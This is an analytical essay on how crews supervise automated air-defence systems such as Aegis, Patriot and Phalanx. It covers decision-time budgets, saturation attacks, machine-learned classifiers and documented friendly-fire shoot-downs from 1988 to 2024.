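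Galluch's sailors demonstrated the settings in a simulator. They launched a missile in well under a minute in manual mode and in less than half that time in Semi-Auto. Under Auto-Special, the missile launched a few seconds after Galluch ordered the key turned to green. The officer holding the key turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the crew let the system fire a missile and then destroyed that missile in flight.

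The key makes it harder to distinguish approval from supervision. With one target on the screen, turning the key to green under Auto-Special is very close to approving that engagement. In a saturation attack, the key would presumably have to stay at green, so one turn would allow many launches that nobody had considered separately.

### How finely can crews adjust each system?

Kahn and colleagues compared the published functions of Aegis and Patriot and found them very similar. Both can identify tracks automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, and fire without approval. The study attributes the main differences to how the Navy and the Army govern the two systems.

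Scharre thinks the design matters too. Patriot crews in 2003 could choose from a handful of modes but did not write the rules inside them. The automation therefore reflected what the designers and testers had intended, whereas Aegis doctrine reflects what the ship's captain intends. Hawley's complaint that the automatic mode gives operators few opportunities to influence it supports Scharre's view. A comparison of functions can miss this difference, because two systems may both label tracks as hostile automatically even if only one lets the crew change what "hostile" means.

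After the first shoot-down of a friendly aircraft in 2003, Patriot commanders left the automatic mode on but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This improvised arrangement worked something like the Aegis key, but it did not prevent a second shoot-down.

Operators can adjust less on Phalanx than on either of these, but its test of course and speed is simple enough that a sailor can remember the whole rule and work out roughly what will trigger the gun. That is much harder with several overlapping packages of Aegis doctrine.

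| | Aegis | Patriot in 2003 | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew can adjust | Separate instructions for different threats | The mode, with little influence on the logic inside it | Speed limits and the firing mode |
| Who writes the main rules | The crew, with the captain's approval | The designers | The designers |
| Main difficulty for a supervisor | Predicting how many instructions will combine | Correcting one part of the logic without leaving the mode | Telling apart different objects that move alike |

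More rules give people finer control and let a system deal with more situations, but Scharre warns that they also make its behaviour harder for users to understand. The Navy deals with this through months of preparation and testing. A military service that copied the software without the preparation might be worse off than with a simple gun.

The options themselves depend on decisions that the manufacturer and the buyer made long before any crew arrived. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and that governments should therefore review design choices before awarding a contract. Patriot fits this argument well, because its crews could not add ways to influence the system that it lacked. Aegis fits it less neatly, because each captain can have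 the doctrine rewritten before a deployment, although only because engineers designed the system to allow it.

### Who may switch on the automatic mode?

The U.S. Army manual uses the term "kill chain" for the line of commanders who can authorise firing, and it directs them to delegate this authority to the lowest level possible. When an air battle intensifies, the authority may pass to the leader of a team operating Avenger, a short-range missile system. The commander who delegates it remains responsible for the result.

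The Navy keeps the decision to activate Aegis doctrine much higher. Only the ship's captain can make it or delegate it, in written orders, to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's fighting systems during a watch. Galluch told Scharre that a ship never sails with doctrine active unless its crew expect to fight. Galluch was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with none active, because a crew can launch quickly by hand against one or two missiles. But the ten or twelve people on watch may miss something if cruise missiles arrive from several directions while the crew are also fighting patrol boats and launching a helicopter.

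Navy crews needed a reason to turn the automatic mode on, but the Army took almost the opposite approach with Patriot. Kahn and colleagues report that in its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default and noted how little time crews have to make decisions about ballistic missiles.

The officers' experience also differed. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three earlier Aegis ships, before taking command of the destroyer USS *Ramage*. The officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shoot-down of 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Scharre compares a ship's commanding officer with a junior officer at a console, so the roles are not quite equivalent, but the comparison still shows that the two services left similar decisions to people with very different amounts of experience.

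Galluch said that the Navy's aim, even with doctrine active, is a "conscious decision to fire a weapon". On this view, the captain makes that decision when activating the doctrine. Bode and Watts, however, consider control at the moment of use the decisive part of human control. They accept that crews operate air defences within controlled limits, but argue that operators have gone from active control to passive supervision. A captain who activates doctrine has made a decision about a kind of target rather than about any particular aircraft or missile.

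### When the computer has learned its rule from data

An officer can read an ordinary doctrine statement and, if it treats tracks above a certain speed and on a certain course as hostile, ask whether an airliner could ever meet those conditions. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many past examples with the correct answers, and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its own answers match. The result may be a classifier, which might label a track as a drone or a bird, or a model that recommends an action. Nobody wrote the rule it applies, and an officer cannot find that rule by reading the numbers.

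A commander can set a threshold on the estimate whether it comes from the physics of a falling rocket or from a learned model. In the invented example, the system fires above 0.5 in both cases. But an engineer can check the physics by hand and predict when it will fail, for instance when a rocket can steer. It is harder to predict when a learned model will be confidently wrong.

In a well-known demonstration described by Scharre, AI researcher Jeff Clune and colleagues produced meaningless patterns that an image-recognition program identified as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence. Training the program to reject those patterns did not solve the problem, because the researchers could always generate more. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists studying AI for the Pentagon, concluded that nobody could know how such a program would respond to every possible input.

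The demonstration used pictures, whereas an attacker would have to fool a radar with a real object or a false signal, so the result may not apply directly to air defence. Researchers have also become better since 2017 at explaining what happens inside such programs, but not well enough for a captain to review one like a doctrine statement. Large sets of hand-written rules have a milder form of the same problem, because people lose track of how the rules interact. After an error, though, engineers can usually find the rule that caused it and rewrite it.

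If supervisors cannot read the rule, they have to rely more on tests. US policy requires rigorous checks of an autonomous weapon's hardware and software, realistic trials, and training for its users. Scharre notes that these measures once had to "ensure" the required performance, but under the latest version of the policy they have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it (CNAS, 2023). Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It may also be more realistic for learned components, since a finite number of trials cannot guarantee how a model will behave in every situation.

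Supervisors can also limit what a learned component may do. For example, a crew could let a classifier label tracks but use ordinary settings to block any shot outside a set zone and range of speeds. They could also require approval whenever the classifier and the IFF reply disagree. These limits would hold even if the classifier failed unexpectedly.

Updates need control for the same reason. When engineers retrain a model, they replace its rule, even if the operator's screen looks the same, so tests of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. A crew could run the new version with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do with doctrine, and compare its outputs with the old version's before relying on it.

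### Israel's alert system and the US Golden Dome

Israel already uses a machine-learning system during missile attacks, but it recommends warnings and does not fire. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* (March 2026) reports that the system draws on about 60,000 flight paths of missiles and drones launched at Israel since 7 October 2023. The data cover the time and place of each launch, the weapon's altitude and speed, and details of the place it hit, such as the weather and traffic density. During an attack, the system processes all this in fractions of a second and recommends to the Home Front Command, which is responsible for civil defence, which alert to issue, to whom and when. According to Ynet, alerts now arrive earlier than in the June 2025 war and predict the place of impact much more precisely.

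Predicting impacts is a good use of machine learning because engineers can soon compare most predictions with where the missile landed. They can't do this when an interceptor destroys the missile. A false alert sends people to shelters for no reason and a missing one may leave them exposed, but a weapon fired by mistake can shoot down an airliner. Good results with alerts are therefore only limited evidence that a similar model could safely decide when to fire.

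Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, told Ynet that the system "constantly learns and improves", mainly through AI. This is useful against an enemy who keeps changing weapons and tactics, but it also makes updates harder to control, because the version in use may differ from the one engineers last tested.

The United States is considering using AI closer to the decision to fire. Golden Dome is its planned defence of US territory against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors in space and several kinds of interceptor. General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, described the future shield as "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, named AI among the technologies it would use.

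Guetlein's first priority for 2026 was the command-and-control system. In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*, he called it a "glue layer" on top of existing weapons' control systems and said it had to be ready that summer. In September, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that the system was taking shape and that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in it.

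The role AI would play there is much less clear. Defense One (2025) reports that officials discussed "AI-enabled fire control" with companies at a symposium in August 2025 but did not explain what it would mean in practice. At the same symposium, Dan Wald, director of AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, spoke of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which would mean they supervise the system instead of approving engagements. This was a contractor's vision, not a government decision. *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Guetlein has defended the secrecy around the programme, saying it keeps information from adversaries.

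A control layer above the existing systems would add its own engagement settings to those of each ship and battery. If it assigned an Aegis ship to engage a missile, the ship's own doctrine might still require approval, or the captain might have orders to accept such assignments automatically. Sharing tracks could also spread mistakes. If a learned classifier in the upper layer labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile, every connected crew might receive the same wrong label, so a second crew's agreement would be weak evidence that the label was right.

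## How much time does a supervisor have to step in?

A supervisor may have several minutes to step in against a slow drone, a few seconds against a mortar round, and no time against the fastest missiles. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the U.S. Navy, describes guns such as Phalanx as built to respond faster than a person can react. The usual argument for automatic firing, that people are too slow, holds for some targets but not others, and the number of targets can matter as much as their speed.

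### The time budget

A person can use only the time that the equipment doesn't need:

Time left for a human decision = time to impact − time to detect and track − launch delay − interceptor flight time

- Time to impact starts when a radar can first detect the object and ends when the object hits. It depends on the object's speed and on how far away the radar can pick it up.
- Time to detect and track is how long the radar and computer need to turn the first reflections into a usable track. In 1993 Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, expected upgrades to cut this from several seconds to less than one on some naval radars.
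- Launch delay is the time between the order to fire and the moment the interceptor leaves, including any time spent turning a gun or preparing a missile.
- Interceptor flight time depends on where the interceptor meets the target. One short-range naval missile described in the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) takes 6 seconds to fly 1.5 km and 25 seconds to fly 6.5 km.

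Engineers often quote a single "reaction time" from detection to launch, which includes any human decision. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed a reaction time of 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. If tracking took 3 of those seconds and the launch delay took 2, a supervisor would have 3 seconds to step in.

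The formula overstates the time available because it allows the interception to happen at the last instant. Ousborne warns that debris from a very close interception can still damage the ship. For this reason, U.S. Army planners use a "keep-out range", the minimum distance from a defended place at which destroying the weapon still prevents the intended damage.

### Five targets compared

The table applies the formula to one target of each kind. The figures are illustrative except where the text below gives a source.

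| Target | Time to impact | Tracking + launch delay + interceptor flight | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar round | 10 s | 3 + 2 + 2 s | 3 s |
| Short-range rocket | 30 s | 5 + 2 + 15 s | 8 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 26 s | 3 + 2 + 6 s | 15 s |
| Ballistic missile aimed at a ship | 60 s | About 48 s in total | 12 s |
| Slow drone | 600 s | 10 + 5 + 30 s | 555 s |

The land-based Phalanx fires at mortar rounds within about 2,000 metres, according to StrategyPage's *Phalanx Mutates* (2007). A round falling at 200 metres a second covers that distance in 10 seconds. The gun can also receive data from separate radars that detect mortar fire. If one picked up the round 25 seconds before impact, the crew would have 18 seconds to decide instead of three. Raytheon, the manufacturer, advertised both "man-in-the-loop" and autonomous operation in 2007, so it evidently thought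 human approval was workable at least sometimes.

The eight seconds for a rocket are slightly more than the three to five that Israeli officers describe. CEPA points out that some rockets fly too briefly for Iron Dome to intercept them. If the time to impact is 15 seconds, the same deductions leave minus seven seconds, so even a system that fired without approval would be too late.

The curve of the earth hides a sea-skimming missile until it is fairly close. In Ousborne's example, a radar 100 feet above the water has a line of sight of about 31 km to a missile flying at 12 feet. Clutter near a coast can delay detection further, so the table assumes detection at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile speed of 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. A slower missile, at 300 metres a second, would leave the crew 51 seconds. A person would have no time to step in against a low-flying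 hypersonic missile, which the U.S. Navy expects could hit as little as 10 seconds after it appears over the horizon, according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast*.

The ballistic missile figures come from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in late 2023. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, said his crew could see such a missile when it was one to two minutes away, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide (Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The table uses the lower end of the first range and the middle of the second. The captain of another destroyer, USS *Carney*, gave 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish", though this may cover more than the decision itself (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*).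 Ballistic missiles launched from farther away are faster than most sea-skimmers, but they can give a ship several minutes to detect them and fire because they fly high enough for radar to pick them up early.

A 2022 U.S. Army manual on short-range air defence suggests a first warning when an aircraft or missile is within 30 km of a unit's area, and an immediate response within 15 km. The drone in the table, flying at 50 metres a second, takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, so the crew have more than nine minutes to decide. Even at 15 km they have more than four, which is enough to call a superior officer. But a small drone that the radar detects only 3 km away is one minute from impact.

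Speed alone justifies automatic firing against a low-flying hypersonic missile, and often against a mortar round, but not against a single slow drone that the radar detects early. US policy makes an exception for time-critical attacks, but not every airborne target is time-critical.

The subtraction also works only if somebody notices the threat. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired an Exocet missile at the US frigate *Stark* from 22.5 nautical miles away. According to Station HYPO, a naval history site, the missile needed about two minutes to arrive. The crew had missed the aircraft's turn towards them, and a lookout mistook the launch for a distant object on the surface. With a minute left, the officer in charge gave permission to put Phalanx on standby. A lookout then reported an incoming missile, but the missile hit before the report reached that officer.

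Time spent deciding also leaves less time for further shots. In the supersonic example, suppose that checking the result of one shot and firing another takes 10 seconds. A crew that spends more than 5 of its 15 seconds on the first decision no longer has time for a second shot.

### Why a supervisor may have less time than an approver

The budget shows how long a crew can take to approve a shot. The supervisor of an automatic system may have much less time, because the system can fire before the last safe moment. If it fires at the slow drone as soon as it has a track, the supervisor has only the five-second launch delay to stop the launch, whereas an operator whose approval was required would have nine minutes.

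Designers could give the supervisor more time by making the system wait before firing at slow targets. The system would then intercept the target at closer range and might lose the chance of a second shot. Without such a delay, automatic mode gives the supervisor less time to step in than the drone's approach would allow.

### Thirty rockets in 40 seconds

Suppose 30 rockets threaten defended areas and the crew has 40 seconds to deal with them all. If each approval takes 5 seconds, one operator can approve 8 engagements, and the other 22 rockets get through. If each approval took 14 seconds, as Lieutenant Kisilov's decision over Eilat did, the operator could approve only two. Iron Dome's launchers fire much faster than an operator can approve engagements at either pace, so in this example the operator limits how many rockets are intercepted.

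Eight approvals is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that the operator has time to deal with the rockets one after another. If all 30 appear together and each leaves the 8 seconds shown in the table, the operator can complete only one approval before time runs out for the rest.

More operators would help if the rockets arrived over the full 40 seconds, because four people could share the 150 seconds of work that 30 approvals take. They would need a reliable way to divide the tracks, so that two of them didn't approve the same engagement while another rocket went unnoticed. Each would also see less of the whole attack. They would all depend on the same radar, so adding people would make approvals faster but not better informed. If all 30 rockets appeared at once, four operators would complete only four approvals in time.

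The crew could instead approve rockets in groups. Six groups of five would take 30 seconds, but the operator would have an average of one second per rocket. If the computer had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a rocket, the operator might approve firing at it with the rest of the group. This risk is smallest when the rockets all come from one known launch area and no aircraft are nearby, in which case the operator is judging the attack as a whole rather than each target.

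Another option is for the computer to fire at the clear cases and refer only the doubtful ones to an operator. If 3 of the 30 were doubtful, one operator could deal with them in 15 seconds. The other 27 would be under system-level supervision only. This approach also relies on the computer to identify the doubtful cases correctly. The machine-gun fire that set off Iron Dome in March 2018 looked like a rocket in every respect, so the computer would probably not have referred it.

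Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call these approaches "management by consent" and "management by exception". They prefer consent because it keeps operators mentally engaged, except when there is almost no time to respond. But a crew may have enough time for some decisions and almost none for others in the same attack.

### Saturation attacks

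Attackers try to create this overload, and the U.S. Army expects enemies to do so by combining different weapons in one attack. In May 2021, armed groups in Gaza launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack, according to CEPA. After a Russian barrage hit Kyiv in 2026, President Zelenskyy said that Russia had stockpiled drones and missiles and timed the strike to make it as hard as possible for the air defences (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, *Dueling Deep Strikes*, 2026).

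Ousborne reported in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were promoting missiles that could be made to arrive almost together by controlling their thrust or planning different routes. The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles* reports that the Houthis combined ballistic missiles with cruise missiles and drones. In a mixed attack, faster weapons may take up most of the nine minutes the crew would have had for a lone drone.

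In automatic mode, targets no longer queue for the crew's approval, but other limits remain. A ship has a fixed number of missiles ready to fire, and many ships can guide only a few missiles at once. The case for automatic mode is therefore strongest when the crew's approvals limit the rate of fire.

When an attack leaves no time to decide, commanders can only decide in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they would want if they could no longer choose. Commanders would slow a fast system down in simulation, work through its decisions with experts, and record what they authorise it to do. Devitt argues that training can speed up quick reactions but not careful deliberation, so the deliberation has to happen before an attack. Aegis doctrine already partly works this way,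 and a directive would be no better than that doctrine at covering unforeseen situations.

### Stopping one shot, all shots or a missile in flight

A supervisor who has time to intervene must still choose what to stop. Under the Army's 2022 manual, an order to "cease fire" or "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against one target, but missiles already in the air continue. Commanders normally use the order to keep two units from firing at the same track. A supervisor who wants to stop one mistaken engagement must find the right track, have a reason to doubt it, and act before launch. With 30 similar tracks on the screen, finding the right one could take all the available time.

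A supervisor who suspects a fault can stop all firing without working out which track is wrong, by turning the Aegis key to red or putting Patriot's launchers on standby. But this also stops the correct engagements and leaves everything the system was defending exposed until somebody restarts it.

The Army's order for the most urgent cases is "hold fire". The crew must stop firing and, if technically possible, prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting. The order is mainly meant to protect friendly and neutral aircraft. It is easy to confuse with "cease fire", which sounds at least as strong but allows missiles already in flight to continue.

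A supervisor can abort an interceptor only if it can still receive commands. A Stinger, a small missile that one soldier can carry, guides itself after launch, and nobody can recall a shell from Phalanx. If the interceptor can receive commands, the supervisor has at most its flight time, which is 6 to 25 seconds for the naval missile described earlier, to notice new evidence, believe it over the original track and send the abort command.

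After a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had directed the engagement, because he had not terminated it after launch and the board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias and considered the reprimand unwarranted. A crew may have no realistic chance to abort a missile even when the system allows it.

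### The cost of intervening too much

Supervisors can also do harm by intervening too readily. Hawley describes crews who are "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that they trust the automation too little and do not give it the freedom it needs to respond to the attack. In a saturation attack, these crews can be overwhelmed much like crews who must approve every shot.

The number of interceptions lost to a pause depends on how long the system has to fire at each target. Suppose again that 30 rockets come within reach at a steady rate over 40 seconds, that the system must fire at each within 8 seconds, and that the launchers can quickly clear a backlog. A supervisor who stops all firing for 5 seconds loses no interceptions, because every rocket can wait that long. Losses grow quickly once a pause exceeds 8 seconds. A 10-second pause lets an average of 1.5 rockets through, and a 20-second pause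 lets 9 through. Against mortar rounds that leave only three seconds to fire, even the 5-second pause would let some through.

Mistaken interventions add up even when each takes little time. If 1 engagement in 1,000 is an error, a supervisor who catches it but also wrongly stops 1 in 20 of the others lets about 50 real threats through for every error caught. That could be worth it if the error would have destroyed an airliner and the threats were rockets aimed at empty warehouses, but clearly not if they were missiles aimed at a crowded ship.

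After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

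## What went wrong when air defences shot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

In most well-documented cases, a person chose to fire at an aircraft that the crew, the computer or both had misidentified. The clearest exception is the US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down over Iraq in April 2003. An officer told his batteries to ready their launchers, and a system in automatic mode immediately fired at a missile that did not exist.

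### The Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As one began its descent, a US Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

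The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The rules of engagement let crews fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. This crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which presumably includes the interceptor's flight.

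The computer mistook a Tornado descending towards its base for an anti-radiation missile because the criteria for identifying these missiles were set very broadly, to cover the many types available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

IFF failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit display may not have shown it. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them might not have saved the Tornado, because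 a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, which refers to the battery working largely on its own and not to its firing mode. A crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The pilot had followed the published heights and speeds for returning to the base, but the planners had set them without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were.

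It is less clear which firing mode the battery was using. The British summary describes a crew deciding to launch, and Scharre writes that a young lieutenant made the decision, which fits engagement approval. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both wartime shoot-downs to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. These accounts are compatible if the crew had set the system to fire automatically at ballistic missiles but kept the decision on other targets, though that is an inference.

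If the crew did approve the shot, they added little to what the computer had told them. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit their radar, so waiting would have seemed very risky, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

The two governments emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed the IFF as only one of eight contributory factors. It agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

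### The F/A-18, April 2003

Hawley thinks that Patriot commanders put their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss because they wanted a "second look" before the system could fire. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot missile killed him, as The Register (2004) recounts. Hawley's report gives the sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
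2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired without any further command.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it. As it neared the predicted meeting point it turned on its own seeker, found no missile there, and homed in on White's aircraft.

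In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, interference between their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

Nobody seems to have intended to fire at that moment. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do in that mode. He also doubts that the launch crew were certain they had hit an aircraft. A working IFF system on the F/A-18 might not have helped, because the air-defence system was firing at a separate track that did not correspond to any aircraft.

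The standby arrangement was meant as a safeguard, but it had made a routine order equivalent to approval to fire. In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been harmless, because an operator would still have had to authorise the shot. The arrangement therefore worked only if everyone who could give the order remembered which mode the batteries were in. Commanders could have required batteries to leave automatic mode before readying their launchers, although this would have slowed the response to a real missile.

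Semi-automatic mode might not have saved White either. The operator would have seen what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, had very little time to decide, and been used to trusting the computer. Requiring approval would have given someone another chance to question the track, but the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently had that chance and still fired. The loss of the F/A-18 is strong evidence that people can lose track of which mode the system is in, but weaker evidence that requiring approval would have prevented the shoot-down.

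### Counting Patriot's engagements

Published error rates for Patriot in the 2003 war range from 18 to 25 percent because writers count different events. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, for an error rate of 18 percent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 percent.

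The difference is an incident two days after the Tornado's loss. A Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board lists this among three "fratricide incidents". Patriot did not fire, so 11 engagements and two errors are the right figures for how often its shots went wrong.

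Even the 18 percent figure can mislead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) during the 30 days of the war, so Patriot units shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. This tiny rate produced a large share of errors because there were so few real missiles to shoot at:

Share of engagements that were errors = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18 percent

If Iraq had fired 200 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share of mistaken engagements would have been 2 ÷ 202, or about 1 percent, but the danger to each friendly aircraft would have been the same. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it described a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, as suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles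 by more than 4,000 to one.

The same board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as certain successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. A crew that had distrusted every missile track might have done worse against these missiles.

### What changed after 2003

The biggest immediate change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force demanded that Patriot units get permission for each engagement. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions remained in place and that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot.

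Requiring a battery to get outside permission before it fires brings in people who may have a better picture of the airspace, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. This requires reliable communications. The Defense Science Board found that data did not flow reliably between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". By late 2004 the Army was fitting satellite radios at battalion headquarters to improve links to higher command.

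The board also recommended fixing the encrypted IFF mode, which it said had performed very poorly in many training exercises and then in the war. It wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, as well as software and displays that would give Patriot operators more control. In a 2007 report that drew on an Army review of the shoot-downs, Hawley likewise recommended that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decisions. He added that accepting the machine's recommendation uncritically would not count as effective control.

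Britain's changes concerned the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Tornado's crew could not use the existing procedures for failed IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

In a 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that crews had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft after years of concentrating on ballistic missiles (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). It later changed Patriot's software, added more oversight to the chain of command for firing, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. But Hawley found in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when the Army tested new versions, especially when a test departed from its script.

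Hawley and Ding disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the two shoot-downs. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a system has many parts that interact in unexpected ways. Ding accepts that the term fits the F/A-18 shoot-down, because it would have been hard to discover during development that neighbouring radars could create a false missile. He thinks it fits the Tornado much less well. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

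Ding blames how the Army and Raytheon developed the software. They set the requirements first and let operators try the system only near the end, when changes were expensive. On this view, giving operators more control after 2003 did not fix the underlying cause. The Tornado evidence only partly supports him, because the tests did reveal the problem, but nobody acted on the results adequately. Someone could also have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles in Iraq without redesigning the system.

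### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had entered Iranian waters to investigate reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

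The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The airliner was climbing after take-off, but the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Investigators attributed the mistake mainly to human error under stress. They pointed to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to ignore or misread evidence that does not fit what one expects, which here was an attack.

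Ding gives more weight to the design of the displays. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued for showing operators whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without such an indicator, operators had to work out the change in altitude by comparing readings taken at different times, in the middle of a battle. One explanation for the false report is that someone misread the aircraft's shrinking distance from the ship as its altitude.

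Another explanation is that the crew may have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. The *Vincennes* had been following the airliner as track number 4474, while a nearby ship, USS *Sides*, had entered it as 4131. A later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway suggests that Aegis automatically merged the two records under 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they may have received data about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. If so, the finding that Aegis supplied accurate data is true but incomplete, because the system did not warn operators that the number had been reassigned.

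These explanations can all be partly true, since operators are more likely to rely on what they expect to see when a display is unclear. The case also counts against the idea that a person's decision is always safer. An automatic mode set to engage only low, fast missiles would probably not have fired at a climbing airliner, though one with broader settings might have, as the Tornado's loss suggests.

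In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its forces were expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority later said the crew had moved the unit without correctly realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. It also said the operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the permission he needed.

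According to this account, the operator fired without the approval that the rules required from someone with a wider view. However, the account comes from the state that fired the missiles, and the governments of several countries that lost citizens have criticised its investigation as incomplete.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile aimed at it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out.

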